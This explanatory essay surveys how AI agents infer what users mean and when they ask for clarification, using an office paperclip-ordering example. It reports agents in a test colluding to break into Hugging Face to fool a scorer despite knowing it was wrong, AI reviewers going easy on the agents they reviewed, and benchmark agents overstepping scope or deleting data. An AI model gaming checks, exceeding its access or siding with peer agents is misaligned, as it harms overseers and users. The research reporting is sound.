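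One of these, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Although OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

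Each ExploitGym task asked the agent to exploit a piece of software through one particular weakness. The instructions stated this limit and said that any other approach would fail. But ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, which was not planned. The agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

METR's investigators concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The Decoder, reporting soon after OpenAI disclosed the incident, had said that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. But within hours of starting to cooperate, the agents had a general way of producing answers that matched the expected ones. They didn't use it because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained an answer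 and to reject it if they had cheated. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the answers the agents already had would have passed.

So the agents were mistaken about the scorer, but they understood the request. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on their shared message board as the attack got under way soon took part. Schneier and Raghavan treated the break-in as a goal taken too literally. That fits the agents' pursuit of a high score, but it could suggest that clearer rules would have helped, when the agents already had clear rules and put great effort into getting round them.

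For these agents in these conditions, the second premise was false. It is less clear whether they fit Bensinger's picture of a system with a fixed goal of its own. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do that. METR attributed the agents' participation partly to a general inclination to help their peers. The agents may also have taken requests from other agents as instructions, and one researcher noted that they had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. An agent with that training might have been trying to do what other agents meant instead of what whoever set its task meant.

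The conditions were also unusual because OpenAI had switched off some of GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards for the test, and the tasks called for hacking. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 that joined the message board were a small minority, although many of the others may never have found it. METR didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

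This doesn't refute Barnett's claim that models usually do what their users intend, since an ordinary request for paperclips has an honest solution. One could test for the same failure in an office by asking an agent to get 1,000 paperclips by Friday when every supplier is out of stock, and rewarding it only if the stock record shows they have arrived. A good agent would report that it couldn't get them. An agent like those in the July test might fully understand that the manager wants real paperclips and still look for a way to change the record.

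If models can identify what people mean but don't always act on it, developers could use that ability as a check. Before an agent places an order, a second model could assess whether the manager would want the plan carried out. This is a modest use of the usable judgements Barnett described, and it doesn't require the agent itself to care about her wishes.

METR had to rely on something similar because its investigators couldn't read all the transcripts in six days. They had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, and these copies often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, the reviewer failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second copy look at the case, and it suggested that the first review might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the action. METR noticed no lies in the analysis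 but couldn't rule them out. A second model in the office might be just as lenient about a box from the fourth-floor cupboard, particularly if the purchasing agent had noted that somebody agreed to it.

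## Working out the intended reading and knowing when to ask

To judge whether the manager would want a plan, a second model has to work out what she wants from one short request. One family of methods treats the request as evidence of what she wants rather than as the goal itself. The system starts with several things she might want, estimates how likely she would be to make that request under each, and updates their probabilities. If too much doubt remains, it can ask her.

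### Putting numbers on what a speaker means

The psychologists Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned Grice's account of conversation into a calculation now known as the rational speech act model. The version in Scontras, Tessler and Franke's *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) has three parts. A literal listener considers only whether the words are true of each possible meaning. A speaker chooses words that would lead the literal listener to the right meaning. A pragmatic listener hears the words and reasons back to what the speaker probably meant. For words w and meaning m,

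literal listener: L₀(m | w) ∝ P(m) if w is true of m, and 0 otherwise

speaker: S(w | m) ∝ (L₀(m | w) × e^(−cost of w))^α

pragmatic listener: L₁(m | w) ∝ P(m) × S(w | m).

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so each listener or speaker scales the results so that they add up to 1. P(m) is the prior, the probability of meaning m before anyone speaks. The larger α is, the more reliably the speaker picks the most useful words.

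Suppose the manager wants either a box of 1,000 clips or a crate of 40,000, and can say "paperclips" or "a crate of paperclips". Suppose also that both meanings are equally likely at first, neither phrase takes any effort to say, and α is 1.

1. A literal listener who hears "paperclips" gives each meaning a probability of 1/2. One who hears "a crate of paperclips" is certain she wants the crate.
2. If she wants the crate, the longer phrase works twice as well, so she uses it 2/3 of the time and says "paperclips" 1/3 of the time. If she wants the box, "paperclips" is the only true option, so she always says it.
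3. A pragmatic listener who hears "paperclips" therefore compares 1 with 1/3, and concludes that she wants the box with probability 1/(1 + 1/3) = 75 percent.

The words permit either order, but the listener favours the box because a manager who wanted a crate would probably have mentioned it. The prior can strengthen or reverse this conclusion. If the listener has learned that only one order in 20 is for a crate, the probability of a box rises to 98 percent. At a wholesaler where nine orders in ten are for crates, it falls to 25 percent.

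The result also depends on what else the speaker could have said. If the model includes "a box of paperclips" as a third phrase, a manager who wants the box says plain "paperclips" only a third of the time, the same as a manager who wants the crate, so the listener is back to 50 percent.

Frank and Goodman tested their model by showing people sets of objects and having them bet on which one a speaker meant by a single word. With a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, the model gives "blue" a 60 percent chance of meaning the square, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle". They had no formula for the prior, the chance that a speaker would mean each object before the word is considered, so they measured it by having other people bet without understanding the word. With this prior, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the bets of 263 listeners.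 However, an office request has far more than three possible meanings.

Like Grice's maxims, the model has trouble accounting for the ban on theft. An honest manager and one who would happily accept a box stolen from the neighbours would both say "paperclips", so the system has to get the ban from its prior beliefs about what the manager wants.

### Pia and Lisa

The calculation assumes that the speaker chooses her words with the listener's inferences in mind. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when some speakers don't. In their task, a builder stacks coloured blocks by following instructions, and some instructions leave out a colour or a number. The builder would naturally guess that the missing detail matches the structure they have just made.

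"Pragmatic Pia" leaves out a detail only when the default guess about it is right. "Literal Lisa" means only what she says, and the default guess is wrong for eight of her 12 incomplete instructions. Each speaker also gives eight complete instructions. The builder sees the intended structure after every attempt, so it can learn which speaker's omissions to trust.

GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each attempt. When instructions were complete, their confidence stayed high whoever was speaking. When instructions were incomplete, GPT-5.1's average rating was 0.6 points lower for Lisa than for Pia, Gemini's was 0.28 lower and Claude's was 0.1 lower. The difference was larger for people than for any of the models. Gemini also continued to distrust Pia if it had worked with Lisa first, which people rarely did.

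The two speakers, Pia and Lisa, left out details equally often, but all three models said afterwards that Pia was easier to follow because Lisa left out more. An office agent could make a similar mistake with two managers who both write "the usual, please", if one always means last month's order and the other is in a hurry.

### Inverse reward design

Developers who write a reward for a machine are also speakers who leave things out. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot should treat its stated reward as evidence about the true one. They compared the designer to the speaker in models like Frank and Goodman's. A designer who wants something is likely to write a reward that produces it in the situations she has in mind, so the robot can reason back from what she wrote:

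P(w | stated reward) ∝ P(w) × e^(β w·φ) / Z(w).

Here w is a list of weights for a possible true reward, such as how much dirt, grass and lava each count. φ describes the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the training environment, so w·φ measures how good that behaviour would be if w were the true reward. β reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) sums the same exponential term over every reward she could have written, so that the result is a probability.

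In the main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass, and doesn't think about lava. The robot then encounters a map that is 5 percent lava. A robot that takes the stated reward literally may drive straight through, because the reward includes no penalty for lava.

In inverse reward design, the robot takes into account that the training maps contained no lava. Any weight on lava, however high or low, would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so the stated reward gives no evidence about whether lava is good or bad, and the robot's beliefs about it don't change. The robot's caution comes from a separate step, in which it plans for the worst of the plausible rewards. If it maximised their average instead, most of its uncertainty would not affect its choice.

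Suppose the office chose "lowest total cost" as its standard while thinking only about shops. Taking the neighbours' box costs $2 if the office doesn't mind, but the system assigns a 1 percent chance that, by the office's true standard, taking it would be as bad as losing $200. The average cost is 0.99 × $2 + 0.01 × $200 = $3.98, which is less than the $9 for the online order. A system that plans for the worst case compares $200 with $9 and orders online.

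The method can also help when a proxy stops being reliable. In one test, two sensors had always agreed during training but disagreed about lava, which one of them misidentified as the target. The robot had no way to determine which sensor the designer had meant to rely on, so it went to a target that both detected. Similarly, if listed prices have always matched final prices, a system has no way to determine which one the office cares about, and should choose a shop where both are low.

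These were small simulated maps. The method worked less well when the stated reward relied on a program that first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. This made it harder for the robot to infer a reward that fitted the behaviour and to judge how uncertain to be about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledged that a robot planning for the worst avoids pleasant surprises, such as "a giant pot of gold". An office system might turn down a free box from a new supplier for the same reason. The researchers suggested that the robot could ask the designer follow-up questions instead.

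A more serious problem is that the true reward, or something close to it, must be among the possibilities the system considers. If the designer and the system have both included only money and time among the things the office might care about, the worst case will never include theft.

### Evidence outside the request

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes how a robot can infer preferences nobody has stated from the places where people live and work. If a robot has to cross a room and finds an unbroken vase in the middle, it can infer that people have been walking round it. The method considers different preferences a person might have, simulates what someone with each would have done in the past, and favours the preferences most likely to have left the room as it is. In simulations, the robot avoided the vase, and it inferred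 from a basket of apples that it should pick more. It broke a vase that stood far from any route the person would have taken, because that vase would have been unbroken whether or not the person cared about it. Similarly, a full box in an open cupboard suggests that staff don't help themselves only if they regularly pass it. Shah and colleagues had to give the robot the relevant features and a model of how its world worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) used learned models instead and reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single state.

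The law offers another way to fill the gaps. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. If a vase appears in her way, she walks round it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. She can expect a court to read an implied term into the contract, and she would risk losing her job, her reputation or her self-respect if she broke the vase. A robot that earns points per box has no such reasons unless somebody builds them in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems need to learn to predict which actions a community would judge wrong, and to treat those judgements as penalties. They don't recommend programming in a fixed list of norms, because the right answer varies. For example, the boxes might contain urgently needed medical equipment,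 or the vase might be sacred. Their proposal is a research programme without experiments, but it explains the ban on theft better than the speaker models do, because the neighbours own their box whatever the manager meant by her request.

Robots can also use a person's words and behaviour to clarify each other. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm carried a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, so "Stay away" could refer to any of the three. A language model compared a demonstration of the task with the shortest path. If the demonstration curved round the laptop, the model rewrote the instruction as "Stay away from the laptop", and if several readings fitted, it kept them all. The full method, which also used a language model to mark which measurements mattered for each instruction, performed up to 15 percent better than earlier methods that learned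 from language and demonstrations, and used up to 4.7 times less data. An office agent could similarly compare past orders with the cheapest ones available at the time. If the office repeatedly paid $3 extra for next-day delivery, it probably cares about speed.

These methods look for preferences that may not exist yet. If the manager has never thought about steel versus plastic clips, she might say "steel" just because the system mentioned it first, and the system would record a preference its own question created. Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell add that people sometimes decide what to prefer by considering how others would respond, so a preference can result from that process and be "not a primitive of choice". They also note that people sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. An office system could similarly order the 1,000 clips needed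 for Friday and leave next year's supply undecided.

### When asking pays

Suppose the system is 80 percent sure that the manager wants ordinary steel clips. A wrong order would cost the office $50, and a question would take $2 of her time. If the system acts, it loses 0.2 × $50 = $10 on average, so it should ask. If a wrong order would cost only $5, acting loses $1 on average, and the system should go ahead. When p is the probability that its reading is right, L is the loss if it is wrong and c is the cost of asking, it should ask if

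(1 − p) × L > c.

If a system is 80 percent confident in its reading and asking costs $2, asking and guessing break even when a wrong guess would lose $10. A rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 90 percent sure" does not account for the size of that loss, so the system would ask whether the loss was above or below $10.

This simple version assumes that the manager's answer will settle the matter. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use the general form, which decision theorists developed decades ago:

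value of a question = Σ P(answer) × V(after the answer) − V(now).

V is the expected value of the best available action, given the probabilities the system assigns at that point. The system asks the question whose value most exceeds the penalty for asking it. If no question's value exceeds its penalty, the system doesn't ask.

A question is therefore not worth asking if every possible answer leads to the same order. If clips come in eight colours and the manager doesn't care which she gets, asking about colour would remove a lot of uncertainty without improving the result. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to methods that choose whichever question reduces uncertainty most.

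Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate the probability of each thing the user might want and simulate the likely answers to each question they might ask. One task was a shopping test in which the researchers removed details from the request, so the agent might be told only to buy a T-shirt. Across four kinds of task and several penalties for asking, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. But the researchers had specified the value of success and the penalty for each question, and a real request doesn't come with those figures.

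The calculation also relies on the system's confidence being accurate. Suppose the system is 98 percent confident about the order with $50 at stake, but its readings are right only 80 percent of the time. It calculates an expected loss of $1 and goes ahead without asking, when the average loss is actually $10. A wrong model of the user can therefore cause a bad order and also keep the system from asking the question that would have prevented it.

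### Corrections instead of questions

Sometimes it is cheaper to show the user a draft to correct than to ask a question first. Suppose the system drafts the manager's most likely order, which has a 20% chance of being wrong, and correcting a wrong draft takes $3 of her time. The draft then costs 0.2 × $3 = $0.60 on average, which is less than the $2 question, even if a wrong purchase would cost $50. This works only if she reads the draft before the system buys anything.

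Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built this possibility into their method. A language model lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, or their corrections to possible actions, and compares the results. In a test with household tasks, the method satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the user's preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. When users could easily correct answers, the method often detected that a question would add nothing. Ordinary reasoning models didn't adapt in this way, and asked for clarification less often when given more reasoning effort.

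Other language models played the users in these tests. The researchers made the assistant's model of the user differ from the simulated user, which is fairer than making the two identical. But the simulated users had a fixed intention from the start, unlike a manager who works out what she wants by looking at the options.

### Too many questions, or too few

Bila and colleagues also let the builders ask questions. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question took away 5. A builder who guesses right with probability p expects 20p − 10 points, while one who asks and then builds correctly gets 5. Asking therefore gives a higher expected score when p is below 75 percent. Builders who have learned the speakers' habits should never ask Pia, and should ask Lisa about all 12 of her incomplete instructions.

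| Builder | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best strategy | 0 | 12 | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1 had shown the clearest difference in confidence between the speakers, yet it asked almost no questions. Gemini spent nearly 59 points on unnecessary questions to Pia. In a version where people could type questions but received no answers, half of the participants asked at least one, and they did so on 37.1 percent of Lisa's instructions and 27.5 percent of Pia's. The people and the models faced different incentives, so their totals aren't comparable, but the people distinguished more between the speakers than the models did.

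Telling a model to ask when it is unsure may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that with prompting alone, models either asked about every query or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing information. The researchers instead trained models with two rewards, one that encourages asking only when the query is ambiguous and one that is higher when the user's reply makes the correct final answer more likely.

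Users can't always answer, either. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which examines 700 underspecified software tasks, separates whether the user can answer from whether the missing information matters. If the manager could answer the $50 question only one time in five, the value of asking it would fall from $10 to $2, which is no more than it costs. The paper also warns that extra questions can fill the model's context with irrelevant material. In *LHAW*, models that asked selectively tended to gain more from each question.

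A system can also ask too little if it considers only one question at a time. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that a question with little value of its own may lead to a more useful one. For example, learning that the clips are for the board papers might not change the order, but it would prompt the system to ask how thick the papers are. Dong's and Nguyen-Hien's methods look only one step ahead, so they can undervalue such questions.

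### Levels of "Do What I Mean"

Yudkowsky's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, on Arbital, ranks designs by how much they model about the user. It shares its name with Teitelman's Lisp facility but goes much further. In the office, the designs would differ in what the manager still had to do herself.

| Design | What the system models | What it does about the paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| No understanding of intentions | Only the task | Proposes theft, a crate and other bad plans until she has vetoed them all |
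| Do What You Don't Know I Dislike | What people generally care about | Drops most plans involving theft or great waste before she sees them |
| Do What You Know I Understood | What she expects to happen | Points out that the fourth-floor cupboard isn't her firm's, if she seems to think it is |
| Do What I Know I Mean | Her preferences | Infers that she wants about 1,000 clips for Friday's board papers |
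| Do What I Don't Know I Mean | What she would want if she knew some further fact | Notices that the printer can staple, so she may not need clips |
| Extrapolated volition | What she would want if she were as smart as the system | Might conclude that she would want to stop printing board papers |

The third design is attractive because it would catch a mistake the manager could miss when reviewing a plan. It can correct her about the cupboard without having to decide what she ought to want.

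The higher designs need better models of people, and Arbital warns that these models could also make it easier for a system to deceive people if something else went wrong. It also warns that users could become complacent and stop checking a system that is right 99 percent of the time, even though it might need to be right 99.999999 percent of the time. An agent that gets 99 percent of 500 orders right each year makes five mistakes, but a manager who has just seen 99 good orders may not read the next one carefully.

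A system that models what users would want can also override what they clearly said. Suppose the manager writes "Buy 1,000 plastic clips", and the system is 95 percent sure that she would choose steel if she knew how easily the plastic ones snap. If the wrong clips would cost her $10, buying steel without asking loses $0.50 on average, while asking costs $2. Under the rule for when to ask, the system would therefore ignore her instruction without mentioning it. Arbital advises warning the user in such cases, unless there is a lot of reason to trust the system's model of her.

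A limit is safer than a penalty for disobeying, which would have to be large enough every time. The $10 penalty had the same problem, since it failed to rule out theft when the online shop raised its price. Under the limit, the system may fill gaps in the manager's instructions and question them, but it may not replace a clear instruction with its own guess. It can still refuse to take the neighbours' box, as long as it tells her. If she types 100,000 when she probably means 1,000, it should check with her before ordering either amount.

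## What developers ask of their models and what tests find

Developers have written rules about when a model may fill a gap in a request and when it should check first. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and lists the risk that a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI wants the model to work out which of its actions depend on guesses about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". In the office, that would mean asking before emptying a cupboard that may belong to someone else, but probably not asking about the colour of the clips.

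The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest; they come from OpenAI, and nobody else can override them. OpenAI's rules for particular products come next, followed by instructions from the developer (the business that builds a product on the model) and then the user's requests. Guidelines rank lowest, and context can override them even without an explicit instruction. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing, even though the user hasn't mentioned swearing.

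This ranking fills some of the gaps in the paperclip request. Root rules include avoiding behaviour that breaks the law, so taking the neighbours' box isn't allowed, even if the manager doesn't mention theft. Under the Model Spec, an instruction also doesn't apply if it conflicts with the letter or the implied intent of a higher-ranked one. If the business that built the purchasing agent set the approval rule, and someone in the office asked it to split the purchase into six orders of $49, the agent shouldn't follow the request.

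Guidelines also set defaults for when the user gives no standard, such as how much explanation to include with code. OpenAI says that a model could in theory derive some of these defaults from general principles, but that doing so each time would be impractical and would make its behaviour harder to predict. A default for explaining code is fairly easy to write, but it's harder to see how anyone could write one for whether the office should prefer cheap paperclips or ones that arrive quickly.

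OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes agents that fill in the details of an underspecified task while controlling side effects. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update to the Model Spec on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That would matter if a manager wrote "our cupboard on the fourth floor" about a cupboard that belongs to another firm.

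OpenAI acknowledged in the October version that its models didn't yet fully reflect the rules. In March 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced tests to measure how closely the models follow them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, raises a broader doubt about whether getting models to do what people mean will be enough in the long run.

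Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. The version it published in January 2026 tells Claude to interpret what people want "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so a single word could be too literal an answer. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new arguments, so rewriting the content would be too liberal.

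The constitution also distinguishes what a person asks for from the goal behind it and from "background desiderata", the unstated standards an answer should meet, such as staying in the programming language the user is already working in. People might not mention these standards even when describing their goals. The ban on theft is one such standard. Under the constitution, Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but shouldn't assume too much about what the user "really" wants. When it works on its own, it should take special care just before a destructive action, since that is when pausing to confirm is most likely to be worth the delay.

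"As appropriate" and "genuinely ambiguous" leave the model to judge when to ask. This is reasonable, because a fixed threshold would ignore the size of the possible loss, but readers can't tell from the documents how often a model will ask.

### Making a model more or less literal

How literally a model takes its instructions depends partly on how its developer trained it. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 prompting guide that it had trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions more closely and literally than earlier models, which had inferred people's intentions more freely. Prompts that had worked before might therefore need changing. OpenAI added that one firm sentence about the desired behaviour was usually enough to correct the model if it did something unexpected.

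This suits a business that needs the same result every time. If a shop tells its customer-service model to quote the listed price, it doesn't want the model to infer that a friendly customer deserves a discount. But the shop then has to state more of what it wants, and a single firm sentence helps with a problem only if somebody has thought of that problem beforehand.

OpenAI's guide for GPT-5, from August 2025, shows how developers can make the model more or less likely to ask the user for clarification. One sample prompt tells the model that when it is uncertain, it should choose the most reasonable assumption, act on it and record it for the user rather than hand the task back. The guide also recommends different thresholds for different tools. In a shopping system, the model should check with the user at a much lower level of uncertainty before a payment than before a search. For the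 office, the model could compare as many suppliers as it likes without interrupting anyone, but should stop to ask if it had doubts about placing the order.

OpenAI now gives this advice model by model. On 9 July 2026 it removed its general page of prompting guidance and added separate guides for eight models, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6, according to Tech Dev Notes' *OpenAI Docs* (2026). The same request could therefore produce a different order after an office switches to a newer model. The manager may also never see the developer's instruction about whether to ask, so she can't tell whether the agent didn't ask because it was sure or because the developer had told it not to.

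### Rules that need interpreting

A model specification is written in ordinary language, so it can be underspecified too. Suppose the office's purchasing rules require approval for "furniture, computers and other equipment". A $15 stapler is equipment in the everyday sense, but it isn't much like a desk or a laptop. Courts have conventions for such cases, called canons of interpretation. Under one of them, general words at the end of a list cover only things similar to the specific items before them, so the agent could buy the stapler without approval.

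*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies this idea to the principles that developers write for AI systems. It points out that courts have appeals and agreed methods to constrain interpretation, while training pipelines lack comparable safeguards. It tests two remedies on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The first rewrites the rules that interpreters disagree about, much as a legislature might amend an unclear law. The second tells interpreters how to read the rules, as canons do for judges. Both made the interpreters' judgements more consistent.

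Consistency helps an office predict what its agent will do, but consistent interpreters can all be wrong. If they all followed a canon that favoured the broadest ordinary meaning, they might agree that paperclips are equipment, and the manager would have to approve every box.

### Limits that nobody mentioned

*AM-Bench* tests five models on 48 practical tasks, such as setting permissions on a directory, transcribing audio and writing a report from access logs. The models are two versions of GPT-5.6, two of DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3. Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones, which blur or omit the goal, the context or the constraints. Each model ran three times on each version in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in all.

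A run counts as complete if the agent produces the right result through the required steps, and as compliant if the agent keeps to every limit in the full instructions. A run succeeds only if it is both complete and compliant. The last column estimates how often agents would have succeeded if someone had answered their questions.

| Instructions | Completion | Compliance | Success | Estimated success with answers |
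|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Vague goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| No goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Vague context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Vague constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| No constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the instructions left out the constraints, agents finished slightly more tasks than they did with complete instructions, but none of those 2,880 runs succeeded because the test still enforced the constraints. In one scheduling task, for example, the version without constraints omits a ban on accessing certain material, but an agent that accesses it still fails. The lack of successful runs therefore shows that agents didn't work out the unstated constraints, not that they disobeyed instructions. When the instructions did state the constraints,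 agents followed them in 98.7 percent of runs.

It's hard to say how many of the missing limits a careful colleague would have guessed. Some of the restricted tools in the tasks give access to protected information, and a person might be suspicious of a tool that opens somebody's credentials. But all 20 combinations of model and harness scored exactly zero, which suggests that many of the limits were hard to guess, like an unshared list of approved suppliers, rather than obvious, like the ban on theft. Comparing these results with those of people doing the same tasks would help to show how many could be guessed.

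Nobody answered the agents' questions during the test, so the researchers estimated how much answers would have helped. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they replaced the result with that agent's average result on the complete instructions. The estimated success rate nearly triples when the goal is missing, but rises only to 3.2 percent when the constraints are missing.

The difference comes largely from how often the agents asked. Only runs in which the agent asked a question can add to the estimated gain, so agents must have asked in at least 24 percent of the runs without a goal. Complete instructions led to success about three-quarters of the time, so a gain of 3.2 points suggests that agents asked in only about 4 percent of the runs without constraints. Asking about constraints could still help, since the same method would put success back at about 76 percent if the agents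 had asked every time and received full answers.

Success with complete instructions also did not reliably predict success with incomplete ones. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates of the five on the complete versions but the lowest average success rates across the incomplete versions.

### Acting on the wrong thing

An agent also needs to know which object the user means. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested this with 69 kinds of software operations job, such as deleting an old branch of code, restarting a service or silencing an alert. They based each job on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. In one 2026 incident, an agent working on a test copy of a system at the company PocketOS reportedly deleted the live database and its backups.

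For each job, Ji and colleagues produced 32 instructions that differ in how clearly the user states the action, how precisely the user identifies the object, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect shared systems. The correct action is the same in all 32. The agents could act without anyone's approval, and the researchers checked what the agents had changed.

| Harness and model | Correct action only | Overstepped | Asked the user |
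|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

Overstepping means acting on the wrong object or doing more than the job required. Ji and colleagues' headline figure is higher, at 55.8 to 67.8 percent, because it counts only the runs in which the agent acted. A score for completed jobs could mislead. In the table, DeepSeek-v4 did the most jobs correctly but also overstepped the most, because it acted in 83 percent of runs and almost never asked.

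Instructions that didn't identify the object caused most of the problems. When the user named the object precisely and the agent acted, 67.9 percent of runs were correct, compared with 8.6 percent when the user wrote something like "the old one" and several objects fit. Vague wording about the action did less harm, lowering the share of correct runs from 50.9 to 29.4 percent. An office agent told to "sort out the clips" can probably work out that it should order some, but "cancel the old order" is risky if there are three old orders.

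Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread to shared systems (64.0 percent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 percent). This conflicts with the calculation of when to ask, under which the same doubt justifies a question when more is at stake. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing object gives the agent something definite to ask about, such as which of three old branches the user means, while a warning about danger doesn't point to a missing fact. But the agent could still have described its planned action and asked whether to go ahead.

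The risk also varied by task. Agents exceeded the necessary scope in 14 to 38 percent of runs on tasks that change a single object, such as a file or a branch, and in 60 to 77 percent of runs on tasks that work through shared controls, such as the routing of web traffic.

These rates don't predict how often things go wrong at work. Agents in real workplaces have more clues about what the user means, and many need a person's approval for risky actions. Each test job also has only one approved answer, so an agent could lose credit for a defensible alternative. But human approval may give less protection than it seems to. Ji and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users of its Claude Code agent approve 93 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests may well have been fine, but Anthropic cited approval fatigue as a reason for offering a mode that asks for permission less often.

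### Noticing a gap and asking about it

An agent that doesn't ask may have missed the gap in the request, or noticed it and carried on. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested these two possibilities separately. They gave models ambiguous questions, unambiguous questions, and ambiguous questions reworded to have only one meaning. In one setting the models answered the questions, and in another they judged whether each question was ambiguous. A separate model classified the responses as direct answers, refusals or clarifying questions.

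The models often recognised ambiguity when asked to judge it, but when asked to answer the questions, they overwhelmingly answered directly. Relevant documents made the questions easier to answer and the models even less likely to ask for clarification. This could be a particular problem for an office agent with access to old invoices, which may contain enough information to place a plausible order without showing that this week's needs are different.

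As in METR's tests, the models may have noticed the problem only when asked about it. Their judgements still suggest that having the model check whether a request is ambiguous before it starts would be a simple remedy. Skipping clarification does less harm with a factual question than with a purchase, because the user can ask again.

*LHAW* removed details from tasks in three existing benchmarks and ran agents on the altered tasks to see whether each omission mattered. It kept 285 versions, including some in which the agents could reliably guess what was missing. The agents had a tool for asking questions, and another language model answered as the user. That model had the original task and answered only questions about the missing details.

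Being able to ask questions helped a lot in some cases. The researchers took 100 tasks from a benchmark that involves many different tools, choosing ones that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete in at least one of three attempts. With details removed, it completed 47 percent, and letting it ask questions raised this to 78 percent. This was still below its original performance, even though it could have obtained the missing information by asking.

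Models differed widely in how often they used the tool. GPT-5.2 asked in 97 percent of runs on that benchmark, while Gemini 3 Flash asked in half. On a benchmark of software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 percent of runs, and its success rose from 69 to 91 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11 percent and its success did not improve, but it had solved 79 percent without the tool, more than any other model tested. So a model that seldom asks may be overconfident or good at using the files it has to work out what the request left out.

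The researchers also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user's time. When told that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 runs. When told that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124. The gain from asking, measured by partial progress on the tasks, fell from 25.6 points to 16.7. A sentence or two from a developer can therefore roughly halve the number of questions, but the results are somewhat worse. The model used some discretion, asking more often when the missing detail was essential than when it could have guessed it.

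### Stopping in time

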